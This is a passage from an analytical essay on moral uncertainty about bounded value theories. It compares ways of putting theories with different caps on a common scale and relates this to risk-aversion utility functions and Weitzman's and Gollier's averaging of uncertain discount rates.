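| α = 1.1 | 11 | 9% | 370 |
| α = 1 | none | 2% | 6 × 10^10 |
| α = 0.5 | none | 5 × 10^−12 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Even spread, 1 to 10^100 | 4 × 10^97 | 1.3 × 10^−22 | 5 × 10^21 |
| Linear view | none | 10^−22 | 5 × 10^21 |

The bounded average from the even spread gives the utopia almost as small a share as the linear view does. The unbounded average with α = 1 gives it a share about 10^20 times larger. Ending the even spread at 10^30 instead of 10^100 would raise the utopia's share only to about 3.6 × 10^−22.

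Someone with α = 1.1 has 53% credence that the cap is below 2, so they think the utopia is more likely than not to be mostly great. But under their V, the utopia has only 9% of the best future's value, because caps above 2 account for over 90% of that value.

The row for α = 1 is hard to classify as fussy or easygoing. Forethought's figures imply about 500 billion stars per galaxy, so a society that filled a single galaxy would reach 54% of the best future's value. This V is fussy if most surviving civilisations would stay in their own solar system, and easygoing if most would fill at least a galaxy.

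Waste also reduces value less on the average than on the linear view. Forethought thinks that a few ways of using resources are probably far better than almost all the others, so a civilisation could easily fill the universe with things that are nowhere near the best. Suppose it settles every star within reach but gets only a thousandth of the possible good out of each. It achieves 0.1% of the best future's value on the linear view and 3% on the average with α = 1/2. With α = 1 it achieves 87%, because the number of stars makes up for the waste.

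### The shares as odds

Since these values come from rankings of gambles, each share in the table is also a probability. A chance p of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is worth p × V(10^22), so it is as good as the guaranteed utopia when p = V(1)/V(10^22).

So a person with α = 1.1 would prefer the gamble to the sure utopia if it offered more than a 9% chance of the best future. With α = 1 the threshold is 2%, and with α = 1/2 it is five in a trillion. With the even spread, a chance of one in 10^21 would be more than enough. V is still bounded in this case, so the person counts as timid, but they would turn down a gamble whatever the prize only if the chance of winning were below 1 in 4 × 10^97.

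MacAskill points out that a view about which prospects are better can be combined with a rule against taking such gambles. Forethought gives the example of someone who hopes for a risky outcome but thinks it very wrong to impose large risks on other people. The thresholds show which prospect is better according to V, so a person could accept them and still refuse to gamble with everyone's future.

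### Suffering

So far, x has included only good things. When a future can also contain suffering, a low cap makes a view fussy in a different way. Forethought considers theories that apply the bounded function to good and bad things separately and add the results. If the common-sense utopia gets more than halfway to the upper limit, and the theory treats bad things symmetrically, then one star system full of suffering gets more than halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation that used 10^22 stars superbly and one terribly would therefore fall short of a mostly-great future.

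Averaging over caps changes how much suffering it takes to halve the value of a future. Suppose the value of a future with g units of good and b units of bad is V(g) − V(b). With α = 2, one terrible star system halves the value. With α = 1, one terrible star system reduces it by only 2%, and halving it takes about 60 billion, or six in every trillion. On the linear view, halving it would take a quarter of all star systems. So when V levels off early, a future loses little value by being small or wasteful, but it can lose much of its value to a small proportion of suffering.

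One could instead subtract the bad from the good and then apply V to the difference. Forethought objects that this makes the result too sensitive to small changes. Suppose a million galaxies contain suffering, with just enough good elsewhere to cancel it out, and one common-sense utopia is added. If the utopia is mostly great on its own, the whole collection now counts as mostly great too. This objection is weaker against a person who is unsure about the cap. With α = 1, the added utopia raises the total from 0 to only 2% of the best future's value, and reaching half would take another 60 billion star systems' worth of good.

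### Only the caps within reach count

The upper limit of V told us little about the shares in the table, because that limit depends on caps that no future could reach. With 10^22 star systems available, the best future is worth

V(10^22) = E[min(C, 10^22)]

which is the average cap when every cap above 10^22 counts as exactly 10^22. If every cap is at least 1, the utopia's share is 1 divided by this average.

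The utopia can be mostly great only if the average reachable cap is below 2, which is a strict condition. The first star system adds 1 to V, and each of the next t − 1 adds at least S(t), so V(t) is at least 1 + (t − 1)S(t). For V to stay below 2, the person's credence in a cap above t must be less than 1/(t − 1), for every t up to 10^22. That credence can be at most about one in a thousand for a cap above 1,000, one in a million for a cap above a million, and one in 10^22 for a cap above 10^22.

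Someone could easily fail this test even if they were almost certain that the utopia is as good as things can get. Suppose they are 99.9999% sure that the cap is exactly 1 and leave a one-in-a-million chance that it is 10^22. Their average cap is then about 10^16, so the utopia's share is about 10^−16. They are therefore extremely fussy, even though they give no credence to the linear view or to any cap above 10^22.

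The lowest caps also matter. The utopia's 50% share with α = 2 depends on the power law starting at the utopia's own worth. If the power law started at a million star systems, the utopia's share would be one in 2 million.

The essay sets aside theories whose value function is unbounded but grows more slowly than resources. In his notes, MacAskill rejects them because they combine the faults of linear and bounded theories. They still favour long shots, as the linear view does, and like bounded theories they are not separable, meaning that what one region adds to the total depends on what exists elsewhere. The averages with α = 1 and α = 1/2 are value functions of this kind, and a person can arrive at them without finding any such theory plausible, just by being unsure which bounded theory is right. The essay also describes such theories as fussier than bounded ones, but that ranking doesn't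 hold for the averages, since the unbounded average with α = 1 is far more easygoing than the bounded one from the even spread.

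## How the answer depends on the common scale

Every average so far has used equal-slope scaling, under which the first star system is worth the same on every theory. A theory with a cap of a million then allows ten thousand times as much value as one with a cap of 100, so high caps came to dominate. If the distance from zero to the cap is instead the same on every theory, high caps lose this advantage and the average always has an upper limit.

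### Equal ranges

Under equal-range scaling, reaching the cap is worth 1 on every theory. With a cap of C, x star systems are worth min(x, C)/C, which is the same as min(x/C, 1), and the average is

W(x) = E[min(x/C, 1)]

Under equal ranges, no theory assigns more than 1 to anything, so W can't exceed 1, even if the expected cap is infinite. In the example where the caps keep doubling, with credence 2⁻ⁿ in a cap of 2ⁿ, the value of 2ⁿ star systems is n + 1 under equal slopes, which grows without limit, but 1 − (2/3) × 2⁻ⁿ under equal ranges. Two star systems then provide two-thirds of the maximum possible value, and 1,024 provide more than 99.9% of it.

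For power-law credences starting at a cap of 1, W(x) = 1 − x^(−α)/(1 + α) when x is at least 1. For the same credences as before, the table gives the value of the common-sense utopia (one star system) as a share of the value of the best feasible future (10^22 star systems).

| Credences about the cap | Utopia's share, equal slopes | Utopia's share, equal ranges |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 50% | 67% |
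| α = 1.1 | 9% | 52% |
| α = 1 | 2% | 50% |
| α = 0.5 | 5 × 10^−12 | 33% |
| Even spread, 1 to 10^100 | 1.3 × 10^−22 | 2% |

With α = 0.5, the chance of the best future that would justify giving up the sure utopia rises from five in a trillion to one in three, even though the person has changed only the units.

The linear view has no cap, so it has no finite range to set equal to 1. The natural way to include it is to treat it as the limit of theories with ever higher caps. But the first star system is worth 1/C on those theories, which approaches zero as C grows. Someone 99% sure of the linear view would then have to ignore that view.

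### Scales in between

Equal slopes and equal ranges are two of many possible common scales. Let a(C) be the value of the first unit of good on the theory with cap C, so that the theory's upper limit is a(C)·C. The average value of x units of good is then E[a(C)·min(x, C)]. The earlier argument about the expected cap applies with a(C)·C in place of C, so the average has an upper limit exactly when E[a(C)·C] is finite.

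A convenient choice is a(C) = C^(−β). The slopes are equal when β = 0, and the ranges are equal when β = 1. When β = 1/2, a hundredfold higher cap makes the first unit worth a tenth as much. If the credences follow a power law with tail index α, the average is unbounded when α is at most 1 − β. This threshold is 1 under equal slopes and 1/2 when β = 1/2. Under equal ranges it is 0, and because α is always positive, the average is bounded.

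The two exponents do more than share a threshold. One more star system beyond x adds the average of C^(−β) over the theories whose caps are still higher, counting the others as zero, and this comes to

α/(α + β) × x^(−(α + β))

This is what someone with tail index α + β would get under equal slopes, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect any choice. A person with α = 1/2 and β = 1/2 therefore makes the same choices as a person with α = 1 and β = 0.

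A scale other than equal ranges can keep the average bounded whatever a person's credences are only if the theories' ranges have a common ceiling. Without a ceiling, some theory has a range above 2, another has a range above 4, another above 8, and so on. If a person gives these theories credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each one contributes more than 1 to E[a(C)·C], so the sum is infinite. Anyone who wants a guarantee against unbounded averages must therefore accept that a higher cap can raise the total value at stake only up to some fixed amount.

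### Choices reveal only the product

The average multiplies each theory's credence by its slope, and nothing else in the formula depends on either of them. So we can infer the product from a person's choices, but not the credence and the slope separately.

Suppose Ann has 50% credence in a cap of 100 and 50% in a cap of 10,000, and uses equal slopes. Ben uses equal ranges, and has only 1/101 credence (about 1%) in the cap of 100 and 100/101 in the cap of 10,000. Ben's average is

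(1/101) × min(x, 100)/100 + (100/101) × min(x, 10,000)/10,000

which is 1/10,100 times the sum of min(x, 100) and min(x, 10,000). Ann's is half of the same sum. They will agree about every gamble, although one of them is undecided between the caps and the other is 99% sure.

Offering Ann and Ben bets on the theories themselves wouldn't distinguish them either. Ann is indifferent between winning a star system if the cap is 100 and winning one if the cap is 10,000. Ben is too, because he thinks one cap is a hundred times less likely than the other, but a star system is worth a hundred times more if that cap is correct. An observer who inferred their credences from their betting odds would conclude that both were at 50–50.

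The even spread over orders of magnitude gives a more extreme case. Under equal ranges, its average is (1 + ln x − x/10^100)/(100 ln 10). The term x/10^100 is negligible at any achievable scale, and the rest is a multiple of 1 + ln x, which is the average for α = 1 under equal slopes. So a person who uses equal ranges and has 78% credence that the cap is above 10^22 can make the same choices as a person who uses equal slopes and has a credence of only one in 10^22.

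I think credences about caps are still meaningful despite this. Ann and Ben would give different answers if you asked how confident they were, and they might respond to different arguments. But you can infer almost nothing about what someone should do from a claim like "my credence has a heavy tail" until they also say how the theories compare.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls the lack of an agreed unit the Scale Problem. It arises even between theories that agree on what moral value is. Makins gives the example of someone who is certain that scarce healthcare should favour the worse off, but unsure how strongly. Theories that differ only in their caps have the same problem.

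Makins's remedy is to ask how much you would desire an option supposing that a theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. For caps, you would ask how much you'd want to save one star system's worth of good if you came to believe that the cap was 100, and how much if you came to believe it was 10,000. I suspect most people would want it about equally in both cases, which favours equal slopes. I am less sure that anyone has a settled answer for a cap of 10^50.

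### Why a distant cap shouldn't matter

The case for equal slopes began from the fact that capped-linear theories agree about every choice below the lowest of their caps. Comparing this kind of value with another moral consideration makes the case more vivid. Suppose you think that keeping a certain promise matters as much as a thousandth of a star system's worth of good, and would think so whether the cap was 100 or 10,000. Under equal ranges, raising the cap from 100 to 10,000 makes the star system worth a hundredth as much, so the promise must also matter a hundredth as much. It's hard to see why promises should matter less when nothing about them has changed.

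An argument from an online discussion of moral uncertainty presents the same thought as a choice. You are 50% confident that value has an upper limit. One option gives you 50,000 units of value if it does, and another gives you 10 billion units if it doesn't. The second option seems better, since it is hard to see why a distant limit would change how much you care about a fixed quantity, let alone enough to make 50,000 units beat 10 billion. A third option offers a one in 10^100 chance of infinite value if value has no limit. An unbounded view ranks this above the 10 billion units, so the third option also beats the 50,000. The author concludes that people who are uncertain about the limit should mostly act as if long shots dominate.

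A commenter objected that value doesn't come in countable units, as apples do. People judge the importance of an action or the excellence of a life without tallying it. Even if each theory could supply numbers, the commenter saw no reason to think different theories' numbers lie on one scale. The author replied that the argument doesn't need interchangeable units, only some cases where one thing is clearly better on one theory than another thing is on a rival theory. The author's example was that creating 10 trillion people if value is unbounded is clearly better than creating 10,000 if it is bounded.

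The reply needs only rough comparisons. At equal credence, preferring the 10 billion units to the 50,000 commits you only to the claim that a unit on the unbounded theory is worth more than 1/200,000 of a unit on the bounded one. Suppose you would say the same about every cap on an infinite list, so that the first unit is always worth at least 1/200,000 of what it is worth on the theory with the lowest cap. Measured in that lowest-cap unit, E[a(C)·C] is at least 1/200,000 of the expected cap. If the expected cap is infinite, the average is therefore still unbounded, even though you never specified an exchange rate.

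But the commenter is right that the comparison needs a justification, and people who favour equal ranges won't accept it for every cap. For example, one prize could be 50 star systems if the cap is 100, and a second could be 10 million star systems if the cap is a billion, with equal credence in each cap. Under equal slopes, the second prize is 200,000 times as good as the first. Under equal ranges, the first is 50 times as good as the second, because it takes you halfway to its cap and the second takes you only 1% of the way.

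### Why a high cap shouldn't win automatically

Someone who prefers the 50 star systems can say that they are half of everything there is to gain if the cap is 100. The more common defence of equal ranges appeals to fairness between theories. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) describe a "zero-one" rule that economists have considered for comparing different people's utilities. It sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a counterpart for moral theories, which treats the best options in a given situation as equally right on every theory, and does the same for the worst options.

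The aim is to give theories "equal say", so that theories with equal credence have equal influence over what a person does. Making two theories agree at a point that seems harmless can defeat this aim. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism, which goes by people's mean wellbeing. If the two agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice about population size, because billions of people exist and each barely moves the average. If they agree about worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism decides instead. Economists who average over discount rates have a similar dispute about the date at which the candidate rates should agree.

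Giving capped theories equal slopes likewise makes them agree about small amounts of value, and so favours high caps. But the parallel is imperfect, because average and total utilitarianism conflict in ordinary choices about how many people there should be, so any point of agreement between them looks arbitrary. Capped-linear theories don't conflict at all below the lowest cap, so agreement there looks much less arbitrary.

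Equal ranges also do badly at giving each theory an equal say. In another of the paper's cases, Sophie has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion agonising ones, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, telling the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Saving a family of four covers only 4 parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian range, and a higher cap would make that share even smaller. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

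Moorhouse and MacAskill object to a version of the method that sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. This version has the advantage of including the linear view, but the best feasible future depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the part we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it was, even when choosing between options whose effects had not changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that an unbounded view should become irrelevant because there is more room for value.

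In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, the same thing happens with a method that rescales each theory separately for each way an unknown fact could turn out. Total utilitarianism then gets less weight in large universes and more in small ones, according to the post.

This objection doesn't apply to the version of equal ranges that runs up to each theory's cap. A cap of 10^30 is part of the theory, so astronomical observations won't change it. However, this version avoids the problem with the linear view only by giving the linear view no weight from the start.

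### Variance normalization

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend a different way to give theories equal say. They take a reference distribution over all the options a person might face, measure how widely each theory's values spread over those options, and rescale the theories so that the spreads match. They use the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to measure spread, so a theory's slope becomes 1 divided by its original standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

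One of their two main arguments is geometrical. With a fixed list of n options, a theory is a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for the value of each option. Theories that give every option the same value lie along a line and never affect a decision. A theory's distance from that line is therefore a reasonable measure of its influence on decisions, and ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values. If you measure distance by the largest single coordinate difference instead, the same argument supports equalizing the theories' ranges rather than their standard deviations. They prefer ordinary distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that this isn't conclusive.

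The other argument for variance normalization comes from voting theory. A small increase in credence in a theory makes the resulting decisions better, on average, by that theory's own standards. Under some assumptions about ignorance, variance normalization is the only method that makes this improvement equal for all theories while using the same scale to make the decisions and to measure the improvement.

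The choice of reference distribution matters a lot. The paper recommends the person's fundamental prior, which is their credence in facing various options before learning anything about the world. Since this prior never changes, a discovery about the size of the universe can't alter the weights. This deals with Moorhouse and MacAskill's complaint, and they find this approach more plausible than fixing two outcomes.

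What does it do to caps? Let R be the amount of good in an option drawn from the reference distribution. A theory with cap C assigns it min(R, C) before rescaling, so

a(C) = 1/(standard deviation of min(R, C))

Suppose R has a finite variance. As C rises, the standard deviation of min(R, C) rises towards that of R but never exceeds it. Theories with high caps therefore have almost the same slope, and no slope is below 1 divided by the standard deviation of R. So E[a(C)·C] is infinite whenever the expected cap is infinite, and the condition for an unbounded average does not change.

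The result changes if R has infinite variance. Suppose the chance that an option involves more than x units of good falls like x^(−γ), with γ below 2. The average of min(R, C)² is the integral of 2t × P(R > t) from 0 to C, which grows like C^(2−γ). The square of the mean, which we subtract to get the variance, grows more slowly, so the standard deviation grows like C^(1−γ/2) and the slope falls like C^(−(1−γ/2)). This is the earlier family with β = 1 − γ/2, so the average is unbounded when α is at most γ/2.

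The table shows the value of the first unit of good under theories with three different caps, relative to its value when the cap is 100. Both reference distributions assign a 50% chance to extinction. If extinction doesn't happen, the amount of good exceeds x with probability x^(−γ).

| Scaling | Cap 100 | Cap 10,000 | Cap 1,000,000 | Average unbounded when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slopes | 1 | 1 | 1 | α ≤ 1 |
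| Variance, γ = 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | α ≤ 1 |
| Variance, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.0096 | α ≤ 1/2 |
| Equal ranges | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | never |

So variance normalization can behave almost exactly like equal slopes, or come as close as you like to equal ranges if γ is small enough. Putting more prior probability on enormous outcomes reduces the weight of the theories on which those outcomes matter. This may seem backwards, but the values of those theories vary most across such a prior, so giving every theory equal say requires lowering their slopes.

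I doubt that anyone knows their own γ. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that, on a subjective view of probability, a person's fundamental prior is a brute psychological fact. Whether the average is bounded was already hard to determine because it depended on the tail of a person's credence about caps. Now it also depends on the tail of a prior that they held before they had any evidence. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by a collaborator on this work, says that the search for a principled scale in a certain sense failed.

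### Stakes

Averaging over theories is supposed to give more weight to theories on which more is at stake, and Baker thinks that normalization of any kind prevents this. Suppose someone divides their credence equally between Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give a great deal to the poor, and Dudeism, a self-styled religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski*, which advises everyone to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should put far more time and money into helping the poor than into bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Normalization would instead give the two views equal weight.

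This objection is strongest against methods that rescale the theories separately for each decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject those methods, partly because such methods can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. Their own version rescales once, across all the decisions a person might face, so a particular lie can still matter a great deal to a Kantian and hardly at all to a utilitarian. But it can't represent one theory as having more at stake overall, as Singer's view seems to have compared with Dudeism.

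More may also be at stake if value can rise to a million than if it stops at 100. Equal slopes preserve this difference in full, but they also let theories with tiny credence dominate the average. Makins calls sensitivity to stakes and this kind of swamping two sides of the same coin. For capped theories the trade-off is exact. Only a common ceiling on the ranges rules out an unbounded average for every possible set of credences, and under a common ceiling, raising the cap beyond some point no longer raises the stakes.

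Splitting your confidence between two scales doesn't give a neutral compromise. Suppose you are 99% confident in equal ranges and 1% confident in equal slopes, and you set both methods to give the theory with a cap of 1 the same slope. The average slope for a theory with a cap of C is then 0.99/C + 0.01, which never falls below 0.01. If the expected cap is infinite, the average value across theories is therefore unbounded, as it is under equal slopes alone. You could match the methods at a different theory, or look for a fair way to weigh them, but then you need another common scale to compare the methods themselves.

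### Three views and two policies

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example of how much the choice of common scale can matter in practice. They divide credence equally between three utilitarian views and describe each with the following numbers, setting the value of the best feasible future to 1 on every view.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
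|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

If you take these numbers at face value, the utopia averages (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.533, so you would give it up for a chance of the best feasible future only if that chance were above 53%. As the essay points out, this threshold depends entirely on having set the best future to 1 on each view. If we set the utopia to 1 instead, the best future is worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1.25 on each of the others. Its average is then about 3,334, and a chance of 0.03% is enough.

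The essay also describes a method that compares the views in pairs. On both the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, the badness of suffering is proportional to its amount, so it seems natural to treat suffering as equally bad on both. The two bounded views have the same upper limit, and any reasons for that limit apply to both, so the distance from extinction to the limit can be set equal on both. These two links put all three views on one scale. With the numbers in the table, the utopia is then worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.00008 on each of the others. For good futures, this is close to equal-slope scaling.

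Consider two policies. The safety-focused one gives a 5% chance of a near-best future, 90% of the common-sense utopia and 5% of extinction. The upside-focused one gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of a dystopia. If the distance from extinction to the best future is the same on every view, the safety-focused policy is much better, and the upside-focused one is far worse than extinction because the dystopia's −10,000 outweighs everything else. Under variance normalization, the two policies score similarly, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. Under the pairwise method, the upside-focused policy is about ten times as good as the safety-focused one, using the numbers in the table.

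The authors don't want to draw strong conclusions from such difficult comparisons, but they think the most plausible methods of comparison make the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. If so, someone unsure between bounded and unbounded views should be fussy about which futures count as mostly great.

In a footnote, they mention a way to resist this, citing a 2024 forum post by Larks on moral trade and large worlds. Suppose the views could bargain over influence before anyone knew what the world was like. An unbounded view would care most about worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps infinitely more, so it would trade its influence here for influence there. A view with a low cap would accept, since a larger world offers it little extra value. Theories with very high caps would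 presumably make the same trade as the unbounded view, which would leave the low-cap views to guide decisions in a world with only 10^22 star systems.

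## The same averaging in economics: attitudes to risk and uncertain discount rates

Many of the utility functions economists use to describe attitudes to risk are averages of bounded functions, and so is the value of a long future when nobody knows the right discount rate. Both cases involve the smooth theories from earlier, C(1 − e^(−x/C)). These all have a slope of 1 at zero, so averaging them without rescaling is equivalent to equal-slope scaling.

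### Familiar utility functions as averages

On the smooth theory, when there are already x units of good, the next unit is worth e^(−x/C), where C is the cap. Economists call this exponential utility and use s = 1/C to measure how strongly a person avoids risks of a fixed size. A lower cap means stronger aversion, so someone who is unsure of the cap is unsure how averse to risk they should be.

Suppose that person's credence about s follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has density e^(−s). The average worth of the next unit is then

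V′(x) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s) · e^(−sx) ds = 1/(1 + x)

and adding this up from zero gives

V(x) = ln(1 + x)

The average of these bounded functions is exactly a logarithm. The person puts half their credence in caps below 1.44, but their credence in a cap above t is about 1/t for large t, which is just enough to make the expected cap infinite.

The exponential distribution belongs to a larger family, the gamma distributions, which have a shape k and a rate θ. A smaller k puts more credence on values of s near zero, and so on very high caps. If s has a gamma distribution, the next unit is worth

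V′(x) = (1 + x/θ)^(−k)

For k above 1, V levels off at θ/(k − 1), which is the expected cap. At k = 1 it is a logarithm, and below 1 it grows like the power x^(1−k). So k does the same job as the tail index α did for capped-linear theories. With θ = 1, three examples are:

| Shape, k | Average value function, V(x) | Upper limit | V(10^22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x/(1 + x) | 1 | just under 1 |
| 1 | ln(1 + x) | none | 50.7 |
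| 1/2 | 2√(1 + x) − 2 | none | 2 × 10^11 |

The functions ln x and √x don't qualify as they stand, because they are infinitely steep at zero. If every theory has a slope of 1 at zero, their average does too. Adding 1 to x removes the problem and makes almost no difference at large scales.

In *A Class of Utility Functions Containing all the Common Utility Functions*, Brockett and Golden (1987) consider utility functions whose derivatives alternate in sign: the first is positive, the second negative, the third positive, and so on. Every exponential utility has this pattern, and averaging preserves it. More surprisingly, every function with the pattern is a mixture of exponential utilities. In *Mixed risk aversion*, Caballé and Pomansky (1996) use the same representation to study how people with such utilities respond to risk, and note that most utility functions in financial economics belong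 to the class.

The alternating signs correspond to a preference that many people have. Suppose a coin toss will leave you with either 10 star systems or 100. You must also accept an even bet to win or lose one star system, but you can choose which of the two outcomes to attach it to. Most people would rather face the bet when they have 100. According to *Multiattribute Utility Satisfying a Preference for Combining Good with Bad*, anyone who prefers more to less and always prefers to combine good gambles with bad ones, instead of good with good and bad with bad, should have a utility function that is a weighted average of exponential ones.

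Some bounded theories fail this test, including the hyperbolic tangent, which Forethought uses as its example of a smooth bounded theory. Its third derivative is negative near zero, so someone who values x at 1,000 × tanh(x/1,000) would rather face the extra bet when they have only 10 star systems. No set of credences in exponential theories could produce that value function, although credences in capped-linear theories could.

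The theorem shows only that an investor with logarithmic utility makes the same choices as someone who is uncertain about a cap, not that the investor has this uncertainty.

Averaging can also change how a person's caution varies with wealth. Economists often assume that relative risk aversion, the percentage by which the worth of an extra unit falls when wealth rises by 1%, is constant. In the gamma examples it approaches k. *Risk Aversion under Preference Uncertainty* (Kräussl, Lucas and Siegmann, 2010) shows that if you know your relative risk aversion is constant but are unsure of its value, your actual risk aversion may vary with wealth. For example, if you have equal credence in two theories, on which it is 1/2 and 2, and an extra unit is worth the same on both when your wealth is 1, then your relative risk aversion is about 2 at a wealth of 0.01, 1.25 at a wealth of 1, and 0.5 at a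 wealth of 100. As you get richer, further wealth is worth so little on the more cautious theory that this theory barely affects the average.

### Finding the linear view in an average

The general theorem behind these results is due to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein. Any value function that starts at zero, never falls below it, and has derivatives that alternate in the way described has the form

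V(x) = bx + ∫ (1 − e^(−sx)) m(ds)

where the integral runs over all positive s, and neither the number b nor the weights m(ds) can be negative. The second term collects all the bounded theories. The first is the linear view, and b is exactly its weight.

We can turn the weights into credences by assuming that V has a slope of 1 at zero. Since 1 − e^(−sx) has a slope of s there, the credence in caps near 1/s is s·m(ds). These credences and b add up to 1. As x grows, V(x)/x tends to b, which agrees with the earlier result that this limit is the credence in the linear view.

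For ln(1 + x), b is zero. The function 0.000001x + 99.9999(1 − e^(−x/100)) is a smooth version of the earlier average, with a one-in-a-million chance that the linear view is right. For this function, b is 0.000001.

The representation is also unique. V′ is the Laplace transform of the credences about s, and two different distributions can't have the same transform. Someone who knew V exactly, and knew that it came from exponential theories with equal slopes, could therefore recover every credence. But V alone doesn't determine the shape of the theories. The function ln(1 + x) is also the average of capped-linear theories if the credence in a cap above t is 1/(1 + t). The credence in a cap above 1 is then 50%, compared with 63% if the theories are exponential.

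We also couldn't find b by observing choices with only 10^22 star systems at stake, because a high enough cap is indistinguishable from no cap within that range.

### An unknown discount rate is an unknown cap

Discounting leads to the same formulas, with years in place of star systems. If we discount at a constant rate r, a benefit t years from now counts for e^(−rt) times as much as the same benefit today. A benefit of 1 a year that lasts for T years is then worth

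(1 − e^(−rT))/r

This is the smooth theory again, with a cap of 1/r, where r is the annual discount rate. At 4%, a benefit that lasts forever is worth 25 years of that benefit at today's value. At 1%, it is worth 100 years. At zero there is no cap, and T years of the benefit are worth T times as much as one year.

The best-known attempt to average over discount rates is Weitzman's *Gamma Discounting* (2001), which used the opinions of 2,160 economists. The survey, emailed to economists with PhDs, asked what real interest rate (the rate after inflation) they would use to discount the expected costs and benefits of projects to limit climate change. *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) reports that the answers ranged from −3% to 27% and that the survey's wording invited a "gut feeling". The mean was 3.96% and the standard deviation was 2.94%.

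Weitzman averaged the discount factors e^(−rt) instead of the rates. The answers roughly followed a gamma distribution, so the average factor is (1 + t/θ)^(−k), the same expression as for the worth of the next star system. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) explains that people with a high rate put almost no weight on the distant future, so the average factor there mostly reflects people with a low rate. Similarly, theories with low caps hardly affect the worth of the 10^20th star system.

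A gamma distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ has k = μ²/σ² and θ = μ/σ². The average total value of a permanent benefit is therefore

μ/(μ² − σ²)

if the mean is larger than the standard deviation, and infinite otherwise. With a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3%, the total is 0.04/(0.0016 − 0.0009), or about 57 years' worth. Discounting at the mean rate gives only 25. In this example, rates below 1% have 11% of the credence but provide nearly half of the total. If the standard deviation were 3.9%, the total would be about 500 years, and at 4% there would be no limit.

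The total also depends on the method used to fit the curve. Freeman and Groom fitted a gamma distribution to Weitzman's positive answers by maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. They got k = 2.54 and θ = 63.08, which puts the total at 41 years. The mean is still about 4%, but this curve has a smaller spread. Gamma distributions also exclude negative rates, yet a single answer of −3% among 2,160, averaged in with equal weight, would make a benefit 256 years from now worth more than the same benefit today.

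In Freeman and Groom's fit, the effective annual rate is 4% over one year, 2.4% over a hundred years and 1.3% over four hundred. A benefit in 400 years therefore counts for about 56,000 times as much as it would at a constant 4%. They estimate that emitting an extra ton of carbon does $15.93 of damage using Weitzman's method and $5.71 at a constant 4%. The UK, French, Norwegian and Danish governments recommend lower discount rates for longer time horizons.

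### The date at which the rates agree

Weitzman's average holds the worth of a benefit received today fixed across all discount rates. Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy*, pointed out that one could just as well hold fixed the worth of a benefit received at the future date, and that this reverses the result.

In Gollier's example, the market will return either 0% or 5% a year, with equal probability, and a project offers a sure 1%. After 200 years, a dollar in the project grows to about $7.30, while a dollar in the market is worth either $1 or about $17,000. The market's average payoff is about $8,600, so the project looks far worse on average.

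We could instead ask how much money you would need today to have $7.30 in 200 years. If the market returns nothing, you need $7.30, and if it returns 5%, you need less than a tenth of a cent. The average is about $3.70. The project provides the same payoff for $1, so it now looks like a bargain.

For rates of 1% and 7% with equal probability, the two methods give these effective annual rates:

| Years ahead | Rates agree about today | Rates agree about the future date |
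|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 30 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 400 | 1.2% | 6.8% |

Averaging present values gives a discount rate that approaches the lowest possible rate, and averaging future values gives one that approaches the highest. On his dispute with Weitzman, Gollier concluded that "we are both wrong", because neither method started from people's preferences. Averaging future values implicitly makes the future generation bear the risk from the uncertain rate, while averaging present values makes the current generation bear it, since they would have to invest however much was needed to guarantee a fixed payoff.

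In the second column, the highest rate dominates only because the date at which the rates agree moves with the horizon. Suppose instead that we fix this date at 100 years from now for rates of 1% and 7%. The 7% rate then dominates for benefits close to the present, but by year 200 the 1% rate supplies over 99% of the average, and its share keeps growing.

The same is true of caps. We could make smooth theories agree about the worth of the thousandth star system instead of the first. The first would then be worth e^(1,000/C) on a theory with cap C, which is enormous for a cap of 10 but close to 1 for a cap of a million. Theories with high caps keep almost the same slope, so V is unbounded in the same cases as before, provided the average slope is finite. To copy Gollier's reversal, we would have to move the point of agreement outwards whenever more star systems came within reach. The value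 of a fixed set of options would then depend on the size of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill found this absurd in one of the scaling methods they considered.

### How Gollier and Weitzman settled the dispute

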